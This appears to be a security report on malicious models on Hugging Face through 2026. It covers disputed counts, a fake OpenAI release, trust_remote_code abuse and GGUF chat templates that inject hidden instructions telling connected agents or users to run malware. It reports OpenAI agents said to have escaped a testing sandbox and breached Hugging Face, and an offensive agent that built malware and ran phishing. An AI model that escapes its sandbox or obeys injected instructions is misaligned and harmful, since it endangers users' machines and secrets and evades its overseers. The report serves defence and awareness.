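PickleBall doesn't rule out every attack through pickle. An attacker might be able to do harm by combining permitted functions, and the same is true of weights_only. Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack that had done this, but left open whether one was possible.

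## Later counts and attacks, to December 2026

It is hard to tell whether malicious models became more common on the Hub after February 2024. Researchers and security companies have published several counts since then, ranging from 91 models to 51,700, but they counted different things.

### What each count measures

Zhao and colleagues report the lowest figure, in *Models Are Codes*, and Protect AI, whose scanner runs on the Hub, reports the highest. JFrog published a growth rate for 2024, and its *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) added a total for 2025.

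| Source | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 91 models | Models they considered malicious by July 2024, out of 705,991 checked, including proofs of concept |
| JFrog, for 2024 | 6.5-fold rise | Increase in malicious models during the year |
| Protect AI, 2025 | 352,000 issues in 51,700 models | Everything its scanner rated "unsafe or suspicious" |
| JFrog, for 2025 | 495 models | Malicious models with working payloads that JFrog detected during the year |

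Protect AI's total is more than 100 times JFrog's because it counts warnings, which averaged almost seven per flagged model. Many of the warnings probably concerned harmless files, as JFrog had found with the Hub's "unsafe" labels. The 51,700 flagged models may be worth checking, but the figure doesn't show how many were malicious.

The 495 is a yearly figure, not a running total. JFrog twice says these models were found "in 2025" and lists them next to that year's totals for other software sites. But the figure counts detections, so some of the models may have been uploaded to the Hub before 2025. JFrog also wrote that it was tracking Hugging Face in this comparison for the first time, so there is no matching number for 2024. That is a little odd, because JFrog had already reported a 6.5-fold rise for that year.

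According to JFrog, the 495 models carried "live payloads", including reverse shells, code that collects passwords, and system commands. A model that opens the calculator also runs a system command, so some of the 495 could be researchers' demonstrations. JFrog didn't list the models or explain how it had separated attacks from tests, so it is unclear how many were real attacks, as with its original count of about 100.

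### Why the counts don't form a trend

JFrog counted 1.4 million new models on the Hub in 2025, 41% more than in 2024, and the 2024 figure was roughly four times that for 2023. If new uploads quadrupled in 2024 while malicious models rose 6.5-fold, the malicious share of new uploads rose only about 1.6-fold, an increase that better scanning could explain.

If all 495 models dated from 2025, about one new model in 2,800 was malicious. The result from Zhao and colleagues works out to one in 7,800. The difference doesn't necessarily mean a large increase, because a yearly count of detections includes models that Hugging Face has already removed, while a check of the models on the site can miss them. The two teams also used different scanners and different criteria for what to include.

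Combining these figures gives strange results. For example, multiplying JFrog's original 100 models by 6.5 gives 650, which would make the 495 for 2025 look like a decline.

Even a consistent count would be a poor measure of harm. In 2025, JFrog found 171,592 malicious packages on npm, a site for sharing JavaScript code. One campaign published about 80,000 packages and did no direct harm to users, while another used eight packages and leaked 83,000 passwords, keys and other secrets. JFrog concluded that "package count is the least useful measure of supply chain risk", though its summary still features the 495 models prominently.

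Counts of malicious uploads also leave out the risk of tampering with trusted models. JFrog found 524 Hugging Face access tokens left in published software, and 454 of them still worked. Depending on its permissions, a stolen token could let an attacker change the owner's models.

### The fake OpenAI release

Most of the best-documented attacks of 2026 did not use pickle. On 7 May, HiddenLayer found malicious code in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a repository posing as OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how the attack worked.

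The uploader had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run start.bat on Windows or loader.py on Linux and macOS.

The loader.py script first created a dummy model and printed fake training output as a decoy. It then called a function whose name suggested it checked the files for damage. The function fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden PowerShell window. The attacker could change the command by editing the text on that site, without touching the repository. On Linux and macOS this step failed, and the script hid the error.

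On Windows, the command led to further downloads. A second script requested administrator rights, set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore the final program, and ran that program once. The program collected saved browser passwords, login cookies, Discord data, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots, and sent them to an outside server. It also checked for signs that it was running on a security researcher's test machine.

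goober2 relied on a person to type commands remotely, and JFrog's decoy machine never received any. A password stealer can run without an operator. It also didn't need to survive a restart, because it could already have sent out all the stolen data by then. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the machine and change every password stored on it, and warned that stolen cookies can let a thief into an account even when two-step login is on.

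None of the defenses built around pickle would have helped here, because the user ran an ordinary Python script. The format of the weights and how PyTorch loaded them made no difference. The Next Web (2026) reported that Hugging Face was also working with Wiz, a cloud security company, to improve its scanning, but noted that scanners catch known patterns.

### Were there really 244,000 downloads?

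Open-OSS/privacy-filter topped Hugging Face's list of trending repositories, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought these numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated" to make the repository look trustworthy.

The evidence is strong for the likes. Of the 667 accounts, 504 had names made up of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only 10 followed neither pattern. Some of the accounts also followed anthfu, a user who had uploaded six repositories with nearly the same loader on 24 April. The repositories' names referred to popular models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

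HiddenLayer gave no similar breakdown for the downloads. 244,000 downloads in 18 hours is nearly four per second, and whoever created hundreds of fake accounts could easily have written a program to download the files repeatedly. The files also did nothing until someone ran them, and the payload worked only on Windows. HiddenLayer didn't estimate the number of victims, which could therefore be far below 244,000.

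Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found that one of the attack's servers had hosted another malicious program, which it traced to an earlier campaign on npm. It considered the two campaigns "possibly linked".

In October, Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that a batch of fake copies of Qwen2, a Chinese language model, used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

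An attack that began with a malicious dataset also hit Hugging Face's own systems in July 2026. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system. SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* later identified the system as OpenAI agents.

### How trust_remote_code runs a repository's files

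Someone who invents a new architecture may want to share a model before the transformers library supports it. They can put their own Python files in the repository and refer to them in its configuration file, config.json:

```
{"auto_map": {"AutoModel": "modeling_custom.CustomModel"}}
```

This entry points transformers to a class called CustomModel in the repository's file modeling_custom.py. The library won't use that file unless the user sets trust_remote_code=True. If they do, from_pretrained downloads the file and imports it, and Python runs whatever code is in it before the library reads any weights.

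The setting makes the user's decision more visible than it was with pickle, where the risk came with an ordinary call to torch.load. But people get used to turning it on, because some legitimate models won't load without it. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) also reported three flaws in diffusers, another Hugging Face library, that let a malicious repository bypass the safeguard and run code on the machine that loaded it.

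### The campaign of 24 November

JFrog described an attack through trust_remote_code in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, published on 24 November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of JFrog's findings, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account had uploaded a fake model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned the same day. Its configuration file pointed to Python files, including one called modeling_evil.py, that stole passwords and access keys.

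The name alone should have been a warning. Transformers already supports the Llama family of models, so a retrained version would not normally need its own code.

The uploader had also put the payload in two pickle files and tried to run code through the model's chat template. PyTorch 2.6 and later block those pickles by default, and transformers blocks the template attack. The Python files got around both protections if the user had turned on trust_remote_code.

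The payload was designed for servers that run models. It collected their settings and credentials and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository, so the attacker didn't need a separate server. A company that allowed its machines to connect to Hugging Face might not notice anything unusual.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the payload ran on the machine that had created it and published that machine's secrets, including an OpenAI key, a database password and a list of tasks. From these, JFrog concluded with high confidence that the attack came from ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive hacking, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog couldn't identify the person directing it.

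Five hours later, the same account, now under a different name, uploaded mistral-7b-utterance. It contained only code, with no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning, as there was no pickle file for its pickle scanner to check. The code looked for folders and services that seemed to belong to a particular system for running models, so the attacker may have had a specific target.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Nine of them were malformed test uploads. ThreatRoundup reports that both places set up to receive stolen data were empty, and no victim is known. Some details, including the openly "evil" file names, look like a test, as with the star23 models. But the leaked data showed the agent was also running a phishing server, which makes an innocent explanation harder to believe.

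### Five malicious GGUF models

Two days later, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the Hub for a different kind of attack. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported five malicious models in the GGUF format, which puts a model's weights and settings in a single file. People use GGUF to run language models on their own computers with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama.

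All five models had altered chat templates. A chat template is a small script that turns a conversation into the single piece of text the model reads, and it runs before every reply. Programs that use GGUF files run the template in a restricted environment, where it can't directly control the computer. But it can add instructions for the model that the user doesn't see in the chat window.

Three of the models came from the account timdedid. When a user's message contained a phrase such as "What is", the template added a fake instruction to download and run a script. This endangered only people who had connected the model to an AI agent with permission to run commands.

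The other two came from an account called Mir2k and had a Windows program attached after the weights. The software that loads a GGUF file reads only the parts listed at the beginning, so it ignored the extra data and the model worked normally. The altered template contained an instruction for the model to start every answer with a command. If the user copied and ran that command, it would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it.

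The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Antivirus software and pickle scanners did not flag the files. In one model, about half a megabyte of filler after the program could hide it from a scanner that checked only the end of the file. In the other, compression disguised the program.

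Mir2k uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates, and added the malicious instructions on 26 November. Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected to come out soon, perhaps to attract downloads later.

Both techniques had precedents. Düzgün credits the security company Pillar Security with demonstrating hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, and traces malware hidden in model files to research from 2021. Düzgün could not find an earlier report of anyone combining a program at the end of a model file with a template that activated it later.

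### What safetensors would have prevented

A safetensors file with a program added after the weights won't load, because the loader has rejected extra data since the 2023 security review. Even one extra byte would stop the 94-byte example file described earlier from loading.

Safetensors doesn't protect against a malicious chat template, because the template isn't in the weights file. It is usually in a separate file in the same repository, such as tokenizer_config.json or chat_template.jinja. An attacker can therefore change the text the model receives before each answer without altering the weights.

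### Downloads, victims and takedowns

Düzgün counted 2,428 downloads of the five models by 27 November, including 1,946 of the Mir2k models. The post's title calls these "victims", but Düzgün acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The number of infected machines was probably much smaller, because loading the models did no harm by itself, and anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the hidden program without the instructions that would activate it.

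The figure of five models out of 3.27 million also doesn't measure how many malicious models were on the Hub, because the scan searched for altered templates and hidden data in GGUF files. Only 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF models, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026).

The models were still online when Düzgün published the findings on 27 November. Faisal reported the next day that Hugging Face had disabled all five and that the download count had reached 2,807 by then. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) confirmed on 29 November that they were disabled.

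A copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama's model library that day, with 173 downloads. Cornelißen found that the two files' digital fingerprints matched. Hugging Face can't remove that copy, or any that people have saved to their computers.
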